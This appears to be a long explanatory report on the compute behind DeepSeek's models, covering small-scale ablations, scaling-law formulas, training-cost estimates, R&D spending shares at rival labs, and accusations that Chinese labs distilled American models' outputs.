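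Generating the answers now requires a large system of its own. One DeepSeek cluster simultaneously runs hundreds of thousands of isolated environments in which agents execute code and use tools. Generation also shares its chips with other work, so the scheduler may interrupt it at any time. Restarting unfinished answers from scratch would bias the model toward shorter answers, because they are more likely to finish before an interruption. DeepSeek therefore saves every token as the model writes it and resumes each answer where it stopped.

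## How ideas are tested on small models before a large run

DeepSeek tried most of these methods on small models before it used them in a flagship model. Small runs use so little compute that DeepSeek can repeat them, while a failed attempt at V3's pre-training could have occupied 2,048 chips for weeks. But small models do not always behave like large ones, so DeepSeek tests promising ideas again at larger sizes.

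### Fitting formulas to small runs

DeepSeek described this approach in its January 2024 paper on its first large models, DeepSeek LLM 7B and 67B. Before training them, it had to choose how to divide the compute between a bigger model and more text, and to set hyperparameters such as the learning rate and batch size.

To find the best division, DeepSeek picked eight compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At each budget it trained about ten models, from small ones on a lot of text to larger ones on less. It then fitted curves to the best results, and did the same for the learning rate and batch size. *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023), a survey updated since, lists the formulas, in which C is the run's compute:

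FLOP per token = 0.1715 × C^0.5243
tokens = 5.8316 × C^0.4757
learning rate = 0.3118 × C^(−0.1250)
batch size in tokens = 0.2920 × C^0.3271

By these formulas, a lab with 1,000 times as much compute should use a model about 37 times as large and train it on about 27 times as many tokens.

DeepSeek also extended the curve of the small models' prediction errors and reported that it correctly predicted the performance of models trained with about 1,000 times as much compute. Such a forecast is useful during a run because performance below it may indicate a bug or a bad setting.

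For V3's compute, the formulas give a learning rate of 0.00027 and a batch of 31 million tokens. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek used 0.00022 and, for most of the run, 63 million. The formulas were right to within a factor of about two, although they came from runs at least 11,000 times smaller. DeepSeek departed much further from its formula for dividing compute between model size and training data, which it had fitted to dense models. That formula gives about 200 billion parameters and 2.7 trillion training tokens. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and uses 37 billion parameters per token, so it takes much less compute to run.

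The learning-rate formula has a weakness: it depends only on total compute. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, found that the best rate depends separately on the number of parameters, N, and the number of tokens, D:

learning rate = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^0.307
batch size in tokens = 0.58 × D^0.571

Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens takes the same compute as training one with 100 million parameters on 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek's formula sets the learning rate from compute alone, so it gives 0.0011 for both. The formula in "Predictable Scale: Part I" uses model size and data size separately, and gives 0.0008 for the first and 0.0084 for the second.

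Li and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese lab StepFun, tested DeepSeek's formulas and their own on a model with 1 billion parameters, which they trained on 100 billion tokens 120 times to find the best settings. DeepSeek's formulas led to a prediction error 0.93% above the best, compared with 0.09% for their own. By Moonshot's curve for AdamW, making up 0.93% takes nearly a fifth more compute. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, because Li and colleagues lowered the learning rate further at the end of training than is usual, which changes the best starting value.

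Their study used 3,700 models and almost a million H800-hours, more than a third of what V3's pre-training used. Even so, a lab cannot simply copy another's formula. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) compares two learning-rate formulas for models trained with Muon. At the same batch size, one gives 0.00051 and the other about 0.00032, after a rough correction for different training schedules. The result also depended strongly on which text the developers used to measure the prediction error.

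### From 0.004% to 3.4% of V3's compute

DeepSeek's papers give enough detail to work out how large its later tests were. The NSA test, for example, used a model with 3 billion active parameters and 270 billion tokens:

6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (270 × 10⁹) ≈ 4.9 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is 0.15% of the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of V3's pre-training. The table uses the same rule for the other tests. DeepSeek gives only the total size of the models in the FP8 tests, so the table assumes those models had as many active parameters as the other test models of the same size.

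| Test | Active parameters (billion) | Tokens (billion) | FLOP | Share of V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mHC, 3B model | 0.61 | 39 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 0.004% |
| mHC, 9B model | 1.66 | 105 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 0.03% |
| mHC, 3B model, longer run | 0.61 | 1,050 | 3.9 × 10²¹ | 0.12% |
| NSA | 3 | 270 | 4.9 × 10²¹ | 0.15% |
| mHC, 27B model | 4.14 | 262 | 6.5 × 10²¹ | 0.20% |
| FP8, load balancing and multi-token prediction, small | 2.4 | 1,330 | 1.9 × 10²² | 0.6% |
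| Multi-token prediction, large | 20.9 | 540 | 6.8 × 10²² | 2.1% |
| Load balancing, large | 20.9 | 578 | 7.2 × 10²² | 2.2% |
| FP8, large | 20.9 | 900 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 3.4% |

Each row gives the compute for one run, and a comparison needs at least two, one with the new method and one without.

The largest run in the table took as much compute as about 780 of the smallest. A lab can therefore test hundreds of ideas at the smallest size with the compute needed for one test at the largest, and it makes sense to drop most of them early. Testing at several sizes also shows how an idea's benefit changes with scale. The benefit of mHC shrank only slightly between 3 and 27 billion parameters, so DeepSeek could expect it to help a much larger model.

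The large test models were about the size of V2, DeepSeek's previous flagship, which has 21 billion active parameters. Flagships also serve as tests for their successors. DeepSeek kept MLA and its mixture-of-experts design for V3 because they had worked in V2, and it kept V3's multi-token prediction unchanged in V4.

### Multi-token prediction at two sizes

In ordinary training, a model predicts only the next token. V3 has a small extra module that predicts the one after that as well. If the text so far is "the cat sat", the main model should predict "on", and the module, which then receives "on", should predict "the". Training minimises

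next-token error + λ × the module's error

DeepSeek set λ to 0.3 for the first 10 trillion tokens and to 0.1 for the rest. The extra task is meant to teach the model more from the same text. After training, developers can discard the module or use it to speed up generation by drafting tokens for the main model to check.

DeepSeek trained models of two sizes with and without the module, and did the same for its load-balancing method. The table shows how many points each added to the models' scores.

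| Test | Multi-token prediction, small | Multi-token prediction, large | Load balancing, small | Load balancing, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | +3.3 | −0.9 | +0.8 | −1.1 |
| BBH (reasoning) | +2.4 | +0.7 | +2.0 | +1.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +6.0 | +1.7 | +2.5 | +3.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | +6.1 | +9.2 | +0.6 | +6.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | +1.0 | +0.6 | −0.8 | +2.0 |
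| NaturalQuestions (factual knowledge) | −0.4 | +1.3 | +0.2 | +1.0 |

Both methods helped on most tests at both sizes, and DeepSeek adopted both. But the small models were a poor guide to how much each method would help the large ones. Multi-token prediction's gain in school mathematics shrank by more than two thirds, while load balancing's gain on HumanEval grew tenfold. On MMLU, both gains turned into losses. The large models also trained on less than half as much text, so size may not be the only reason.

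Chance probably explains some of them too. The report gives one pair of models for each comparison, and HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a gain of 6.1 points means solving ten more.

Researchers often compare prediction errors instead, because these are less noisy than test scores. Multi-token prediction barely changed them. The small model's error on the Pile stayed at 0.729 bits per byte, and the large one's fell from 0.658 to 0.657. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models trained on the same text have the same abilities if their prediction errors are equal. Either multi-token prediction is an exception, or much of its apparent benefit in test scores was luck.

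### What small tests miss

Small models are more sensitive to their hyperparameters than larger ones. Lourie and colleagues, who work at Meta and New York University, trained models with 4 million to 268 million parameters, using many random combinations of hyperparameters. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The team found no regular relationship between compute and prediction error when it tried only four combinations at each size, and it needed 256 to fit an accurate curve. A good idea can therefore fail a test on a small model just because the hyperparameters were wrong.

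Such errors have misled labs before. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded that labs should increase the number of parameters much faster than the amount of training text. Labs followed this advice and trained on too little text until 2022, when Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow at the same rate. Researchers later traced the mistake to details that matter most in small models, such as how to count parameters and tune the settings at each size.

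Even with careful tuning, small errors add up when a lab extends a curve far beyond its data. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend using small tests mainly to learn which of two designs does better as models grow. They tried this on the question of whether a transformer should normalise its vectors before or after each layer's calculation. Their small-model results indicated that normalising before was better, a conclusion the field had taken years to reach.

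Some failures appear only after a certain amount of training. Unconstrained hyper-connections destabilised Xie and colleagues' 27-billion-parameter model after around 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is more than the 9-billion-parameter model's entire training used. If DeepSeek had stopped testing at 9 billion parameters, it might have missed the problem. Moonshot likewise did not discover that attention scores exploded under Muon until it trained a test model with 53 billion parameters.

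Small tests can also lead researchers to reject ideas that would work under other conditions. Yuan and colleagues rejected a separately trained token selector after testing it on a model with 3 billion parameters, but DeepSeek later used a similar one successfully in DSA, where the model had already learned full attention.

Reinforcement learning is hard to test on small models because it has little effect on them. For this reason, Yuan and colleagues instead used DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions to teach their NSA model to reason.

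### The spikes in V4's training

DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier checkpoint while training V3. During V4's training, extreme values in the expert layers repeatedly caused spikes in prediction error, for which *DeepSeek-V4* describes two remedies.

The first technique, SwiGLU clamping, limits the values directly. Each expert computes two vectors from the token's vector, a gate and a linear part, and multiplies them entry by entry, so two entries of 100 give a product of 10,000. DeepSeek kept the entries of the linear part between −10 and 10 and capped those of the gate at 10, so no product could exceed 100. It credits the technique to OpenAI.

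The second remedy, anticipatory routing, chooses each token's experts using slightly older parameters, to break what DeepSeek describes as a vicious cycle caused by the routing. Loading two versions of a model with 1.6 trillion parameters would be slow, so the software fetches each batch several steps early, chooses the experts with the parameters at that moment, and stores only the choices.

When a spike occurs, the software rolls training back a short way, switches on anticipatory routing for a while, and then returns to normal training. The method is rarely active, so it adds almost nothing to the total time.

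DeepSeek cannot fully explain the remedies. The cause of the spikes is hard to isolate because V4 changed V3's attention, optimizer, residual connections and routing together. The published tests had mostly examined these changes one at a time (mHC without Muon, for instance) and with far less compute. Testing every combination at full size would take many times as much compute as the final run, so some problems will always first appear during that run.

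### Who decides what to test

Most of what outsiders know about how DeepSeek chooses its experiments comes from Liang, who has an interest in attracting researchers and investors. In the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, Liang said that MLA began when one young researcher reviewed how attention had developed and thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months getting it to work.

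Liang also said that anyone at DeepSeek could use the training cluster at any time without approval. Researchers choose their own projects and collaborators, and once an idea shows promise, management assigns people and chips to it.

Two years later, Liang gave investors a similar account, according to leaked minutes described in ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. In the minutes, he says assigned work should take up no more than half of a researcher's time, and researchers can spend the rest on whatever interests them if compute is available. That condition suggests that access to chips is more restricted than the 2024 account implied.

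The sizes of the tests make Liang's account plausible. At V3's training speed, the smallest mHC run would take about 120 chip-hours, so 64 chips could finish it in under two hours. DeepSeek has enough chips to let every researcher start runs that small. The large FP8 run would take about 91,000 chip-hours, or nearly two days on all the chips that trained V3, so someone has to decide whether it is worth delaying other work.

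The papers' author lists also fit Liang's description of people moving freely between projects. NSA changes attention and mHC changes the connections between layers, yet at least ten people worked on both papers, including Liang.

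## How much compute the research and the final runs used

The tests in DeepSeek's papers each used between 0.004% and 3.4% of V3's pre-training compute. DeepSeek has not said how many other tests it ran, or how many of them failed, so estimates of its total R&D compute must rely on indirect evidence.

### What the $5.576 million covers

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* divides V3's training cost into three stages, on the assumption that an H800 rents for $2 an hour.

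| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek adds that these costs exclude "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". It did not present $5.576 million as the cost of developing V3, though many readers took it that way, as Nathan Lambert points out in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*. The total also leaves out salaries and the cost of the R1-type model that supplied some of V3's post-training data. Turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000 in chip time.

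The $2 hourly rate is a rental price, but DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster. The same chip-hours would cost $4.2 million at $1.50 an hour and $8.4 million at $3.

Epoch AI found no evidence for some readers' suspicion that DeepSeek had understated the compute used in its final run. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B took 30.8 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek's run, but it is a dense model with 11 times as many active parameters.

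### V4 and the largest current runs

The rule of six operations per active parameter and token also gives an estimate for V4 and other recent Chinese models.

| Model | Active parameters (billion) | Tokens (trillion) | Pre-training FLOP | Multiple of V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 | 14.8 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 |
| V4-Flash | 13 | 32 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 0.8 |
| V4-Pro | 49 | 33 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 |
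| V4.1-Flash | 16 | 45 | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 |
| LongCat 2.0 | 48 | 35 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 3.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 | 35 (assumed) | 2.2 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 |

V4.1-Flash uses only 8 billion parameters for most prompt tokens, but in training it must predict the next token at every position, so the table assumes the full 16 billion. Moonshot has not disclosed how much text it used to train Kimi K3, so Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, uses the amount for the delivery company Meituan's LongCat 2.0 and estimates 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the rule gives.

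At V3's cost per FLOP, pre-training V4-Pro would have cost about $16 million and V4-Flash about $4 million. The real costs may be quite different. V4 has a new architecture, and Cunningham cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of its training.

Even K3's run was small by American standards. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 52 times V4-Pro's pre-training compute and 23 times K3's. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a guess of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the largest models of 2026, or 134 times V4-Pro's figure, but does not identify those models with confidence. These ratios somewhat overstate the gap if the American figures include post-training, which the table leaves out. V3.2's post-training used more than a tenth as much compute as its pre-training.

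Epoch also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, it would have grown 8.5-fold in the 16 months between V3 and V4, while the compute used for DeepSeek's largest run grew threefold.

### The share of spending that goes to final runs

The best evidence on R&D compute comes from two of DeepSeek's competitors, MiniMax and Z.ai, which listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to disclose their spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared this spending with the estimated cost of the models each company released. They also compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

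| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. Companies pay for most of this work months before a release, so Denain and Wu matched each period's spending to the models released one quarter later.

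The companies disclosed total spending but not the cost of each model, so Denain and Wu estimated each model's cost from the number of operations needed to train it. They used the H800's peak speed, a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, and a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pre-training and lower for reinforcement learning. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn mostly from these ranges. Each draw used the same price and utilisation for all of a company's models, so errors in one model's cost do not cancel out errors in another's.

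The two ranges allow the estimated cost of a single model to vary by a factor of 4.7. The estimate for V3 is $2.6 million to $12.1 million, using the higher peak speed that Denain and Wu use for models trained in FP8. DeepSeek's reported pre-training cost of $5.3 million is well within that range, which suggests that the method is sound but imprecise.

MiniMax's share is the least certain of the three because much of it depends on one video model, Hailuo 02. MiniMax published too little about Hailuo to estimate its compute precisely, and Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million, with a median of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because MiniMax's total spending still includes the research for Hailuo.

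The estimated share of Z.ai's R&D compute that went to final runs could be too high, because its disclosed spending covers computing services bought from other companies but not the hardware it owns. If Z.ai also ran experiments on its own chips, its R&D total was larger and the final runs' share was smaller.

Also, the shares measure spending rather than FLOP. A final run's share of the FLOP is probably higher, because it keeps chips much busier than research does. During research, chips sit idle between experiments, when jobs crash, and while researchers look for bugs.

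Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from others which ideas work and skip many of the experiments. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai does not. The differences between the shares are weak evidence either way, because there are only three companies and the margins of error are wide. The finding that final runs took a minority of the money is much firmer, since it holds for companies whose budgets differ by a factor of 35.

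### What these shares would mean for V3

If V3's final run took the same share of R&D compute spending as at these companies, the whole programme would have cost:

- $5.576 million / 0.226 = $25 million at MiniMax's share
- $5.576 million / 0.123 = $45 million at Z.ai's share
- $5.576 million / 0.096 = $58 million at OpenAI's share

At $2 an hour, that is 12 to 29 million chip-hours. Ten thousand H800s provide 88 million chip-hours a year, so DeepSeek could plausibly have had that much computing time.

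This range is only an illustration, and DeepSeek may well fall outside it. Its efficiency methods made V3's final run cheaper but required extra experiments to develop. Both effects lower the final run's share of the total, so the true total could be above $58 million. On the other hand, DeepSeek could build on published work, and its engineers may have wasted less chip time than those at other labs.

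The shares also differ in what they cover. Denain and Wu compare a year's spending with all the models it produced. DeepSeek released V2 and several other models in 2024, and V3 drew on much of the research done for V2, so how much of that research to count towards V3 is partly a matter of choice.

Two other estimates are based on judgement rather than accounts. Lambert thinks the pre-training experiments for V3 probably took two to four times the compute of the reported run. With the run itself included, the total is $17 million to $28 million, excluding side projects. In Lambert's own work on Tülu 3, a post-training project at the research institute Ai2, the team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before it was happy with the recipe, and a cost table like DeepSeek's would count only one of them. Cunningham suggests that a final run may be a fifth or less of a programme's compute, which would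 put V3's total at $28 million or more.

### Chips owned, yearly spending and the cost of one run

In January 2025, while newspapers were quoting a cost of under $6 million, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published a much higher estimate. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated DeepSeek's total investment in servers at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate them. They believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. DeepSeek shared these chips with its parent fund, High-Flyer, and the two companies used them for trading, serving customers and research.

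Many people took this as proof that DeepSeek had lied about V3. But $1.6 billion is the price of all the servers, which last for years, while $5.6 million is the rent for some of them for two months. V3's final run used 2,048 chips, or about 4% of 50,000, for 57 days. If the servers last four years and the $944 million covers the same period, the run's part of the cost is

($1.6 billion + $0.944 billion) × (2,048 / 50,000) × (57 / 1,461 days) ≈ $4.1 million

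This estimate, which is close to DeepSeek's figure, treats all the chips as equally expensive. An H800 costs more than an H20, so the true amount would be somewhat higher.

Under the same assumptions, the whole fleet costs about $640 million a year. Lambert, who also counts salaries, thinks a year of DeepSeek's operations costs closer to $500 million. The next table compares the amounts.

| Amount | What it pays for |
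|---|---|
| $5.6 million | Rent of 2,048 chips for V3's final run |
| $25 million to $58 million | V3's R&D compute, if DeepSeek's spending resembled that of the three companies |
| About $500 million | A year of DeepSeek's operations, in Lambert's estimate |
| $1.6 billion | All the servers, for as long as they last, including those used by High-Flyer |

V3's training run used 0.6% of the hours that 50,000 chips provide in a year. The rest went to research, other models, customers and trading, and nobody outside the company knows how much went to each.

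SemiAnalysis may have overestimated how many chips DeepSeek had. In July 2026, comments from an investor meeting spread online and were widely attributed to Liang, according to Fan and Li (2026) in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*. Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 H100s and had added much of this in the previous two months (Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei’s AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*). The estimate by Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis was already equivalent to 24,500 H100s in January 2025, if the 30,000 chips they did not itemise were all H20s, each with 15% of an H100's speed.

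Both figures could be right if Liang left out chips that High-Flyer uses. Liang also had a reason to stress scarcity, since investors' money would pay for more chips. According to minutes seen by the news service Yicai, he told the same investors that "the biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources" (Zhang, in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*). DeepSeek later raised nearly $16 billion in October 2026 (The Information, *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*).

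By either count, DeepSeek has far fewer chips than the leading American labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million. OpenAI devoted about half of its 2025 compute to R&D, and that half would be more than 40 times Liang's figure for DeepSeek's total.

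### What published innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute individual innovations took, which spending figures cannot show. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, listed 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and found the paper that introduced each one. For each paper, Barnett added up the estimated FLOP used to train every model, including those trained for ablations. For example, the estimated total for the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer is 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on one machine with eight chips.

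Nine of the innovations took almost no FLOP. Most of these are faster ways to do the same calculation, such as splitting a model across chips. The result is mathematically identical, so researchers do not have to train a model to check its quality, but they do need many chips to measure the speed. One such 2021 paper used hardware with the combined speed of about 480 H100s.

For the other innovations, the compute per paper grew by a factor of 2.53 a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), and the speed of the hardware researchers used grew by a factor of 2.14. Computing speed per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so researchers were also spending more money on each innovation.

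Barnett then asked how many innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. About half of the innovations used no more FLOP than OpenAI needed to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

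V3 uses 17 of the 36 innovations, and DeepSeek developed five of those itself. Their costs come from Barnett's appendix.

| DeepSeek's innovation | FLOP in the experiments | Share of V3's pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | 1.74 × 10²³ | 5.3% |
| Multi-head latent attention | 1.56 × 10²³ | 4.7% |
| Fine-grained mixture of experts | 1.19 × 10²³ | 3.6% |
| Test of fill-in-the-middle training | 8.6 × 10²² | 2.6% |
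| Load balancing without a penalty | 2.8 × 10²¹ | 0.1% |
| Total | 5.4 × 10²³ | 16% |

(Fill-in-the-middle training, which OpenAI researchers introduced, teaches a model to complete a gap in a text from what stands on both sides of it.)

All five are in the more compute-intensive half of Barnett's list, and DeepSeek's tests of each would have exceeded the GPT-2 limit. The finding that half of all innovations need little compute therefore rests on other people's work, much of it several years older. Yet DeepSeek had enough compute for even these five. At V3's training speed, all the experiments in the table would take about 440,000 chip-hours, or less than two days on 10,000 H800s.

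The other 12 innovations in V3 took about as much compute to develop as DeepSeek's five. Most of that went to Meta's original work on multi-token prediction, which used 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP. This is more than twice what DeepSeek used to test its own version. Barnett warns that companies tend to cite their own research, so DeepSeek's share of the list is probably overstated.

Barnett's totals count only published work on successful ideas, so they leave out failed experiments, early explorations and most later tests at larger scale. For V3, the appendix counts the small models in Wang and colleagues' original paper on load balancing, but not the larger ones that DeepSeek trained for the V3 report, which took about 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP. It also leaves out DeepSeek's comparisons of FP8 with BF16, which took roughly 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Adding these nearly doubles the total, to about 30% of V3's pre-training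 compute, or less if some of the comparisons shared a baseline model.

The spending shares suggest that DeepSeek did much more work than it published. If DeepSeek resembled the three companies, everything other than V3's final run cost 3.4 to 9.4 times as much as the run. The published experiments would then make up only 2% to 9% of that other work. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs, so their share of the spending would be higher than their share of the FLOP, but hardly by enough to account for the difference. The remainder would have gone to failed ideas, searches for good settings, training data and models that DeepSeek never released.

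Barnett calls the totals a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but not on the compute they needed. Under a strict limit, they could test ideas on smaller models and stop unpromising runs sooner. The estimates also exclude closed models and post-training, which has taken a growing share of DeepSeek's compute. If the trend continues, the median innovation that requires training runs will take about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, almost a third of the compute used to pre-train V3. Ten thousand H800s could supply that in three and a half days. A lab with a fixed stock of chips could still develop any one such innovation, but each would leave less time on them for other attempts.

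## Distillation, published research and chips abroad as other sources of low cost

A lab's own spending does not include work that others paid for. In 2026, American companies and officials accused most of the leading Chinese labs of training on the outputs of American models. Chinese labs have also built on published research, and some may have had better chips than they disclosed.

### Why a stronger model's answers save compute

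In distillation, a student model learns from answers written by a stronger teacher model. This saves compute mainly because the student does not have to find good answers by trial and error. If a model solves a hard problem 1% of the time and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, it would write about a million tokens for every correct answer in reinforcement learning. A teacher that solves the problem 80% of the time, with attempts of the same length, would write 12,500.

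A student model trained on a teacher's answers can process each finished answer all at once instead of generating its own answer token by token. A worked solution also shows the student which token to write at each step, whereas GRPO gives only a single score per answer.

A lab that uses a competitor's closed model usually gets little more than the text it generates, whereas DeepSeek could copy the full probabilities from its own specialist models for V4. The lab can still use the closed model to grade answers, so it doesn't have to train a reward model.

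### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, does not sell access to it in China. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, added four companies and much larger numbers. The table shows how many exchanges with Claude Anthropic attributes to each lab.

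| Lab | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure | |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | not accused | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
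| Xiaomi | not accused | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

The seventh company, SenseTime, allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

These counts do not directly measure training data. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers to the customers, and kept some of those answers for training.

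Anthropic says it identified the labs with high confidence and, in DeepSeek's case, identified individual researchers. It has described the kinds of evidence it used but has not published the underlying records. It also competes with these labs and supports export controls. In February Anthropic argued that the labs' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, and so does not show that innovation can get around the controls.

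OpenAI has made similar complaints since early 2025. On 12 February 2026 it sent American lawmakers a memo about DeepSeek, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Computer Weekly reported that OpenAI used the memo to accuse DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work. According to Just Security, the memo also described code DeepSeek employees had written to access American models.

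In September 2026, OpenAI accused people working for Moonshot of being behind part of another distillation campaign. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI cited security reasons for not publishing evidence of the link to Moonshot. The article includes no reply from Moonshot.

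In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Anthropic's September report does not support the claim about Fable. It describes Moonshot's campaign as targeting the Opus models, and it mentions only one attempt to distill Fable, which Zhipu abandoned. But the report covers only selected cases.

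China rejected the July accusation and said its AI sector had progressed independently, according to *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers also pointed to Kimi K3's technical innovations and objected that officials had shown no evidence.

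DeepSeek has addressed the question of distillation only for V3 and R1. Answers from OpenAI's models ended up in V3's training text, but *DeepSeek-R1* says that DeepSeek did not add them deliberately.

The dates limit which models the alleged campaigns could have helped. The 12.1 million exchanges in July came too late for V4, which DeepSeek released in April 2026, but not for V4.1-Flash, released in September. For V3, released in December 2024, and R1, the relevant claim comes from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. On 8 September 2026 they named six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, and said the campaigns went back to at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*.

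### How much distillation saves

The best public evidence comes from DeepSeek, which fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the results.

| Model | Active parameters (billion) | AIME (%) | MATH (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
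| Distilled Qwen 14B | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The smallest model keeps most of R1's score on MATH but less than half on AIME and GPQA. Distillation therefore transfers some abilities to small models much better than it transfers others.

The training itself takes very little compute. Epoch AI puts the text needed to distil R1 at around 4 billion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, that comes to

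6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

At V3's training speed, this would take about 620 chip-hours, compared with the 147,000 that DeepSeek used for R1 and R1-Zero. But distillation also requires a trained teacher and a pre-trained student, and Alibaba had paid for the student's pre-training.

*DeepSeek-R1* also compares distillation from a stronger model with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 47.0% on AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while the distilled version scored 72.6% and took much less compute to train.

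To estimate the effect on a broad range of abilities, Epoch AI looks at two other cases:

- Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so its contribution was probably smaller.
- OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, though the mini models do worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge.

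Epoch AI guesses from two cases that distillation can make a lab's compute go several times as far, but probably not ten times. If the factor were four, a lab with a tenth of a rival's compute would still be at a 2.5-fold disadvantage. The evidence is thin, because one case is measured in tokens and the other in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute.

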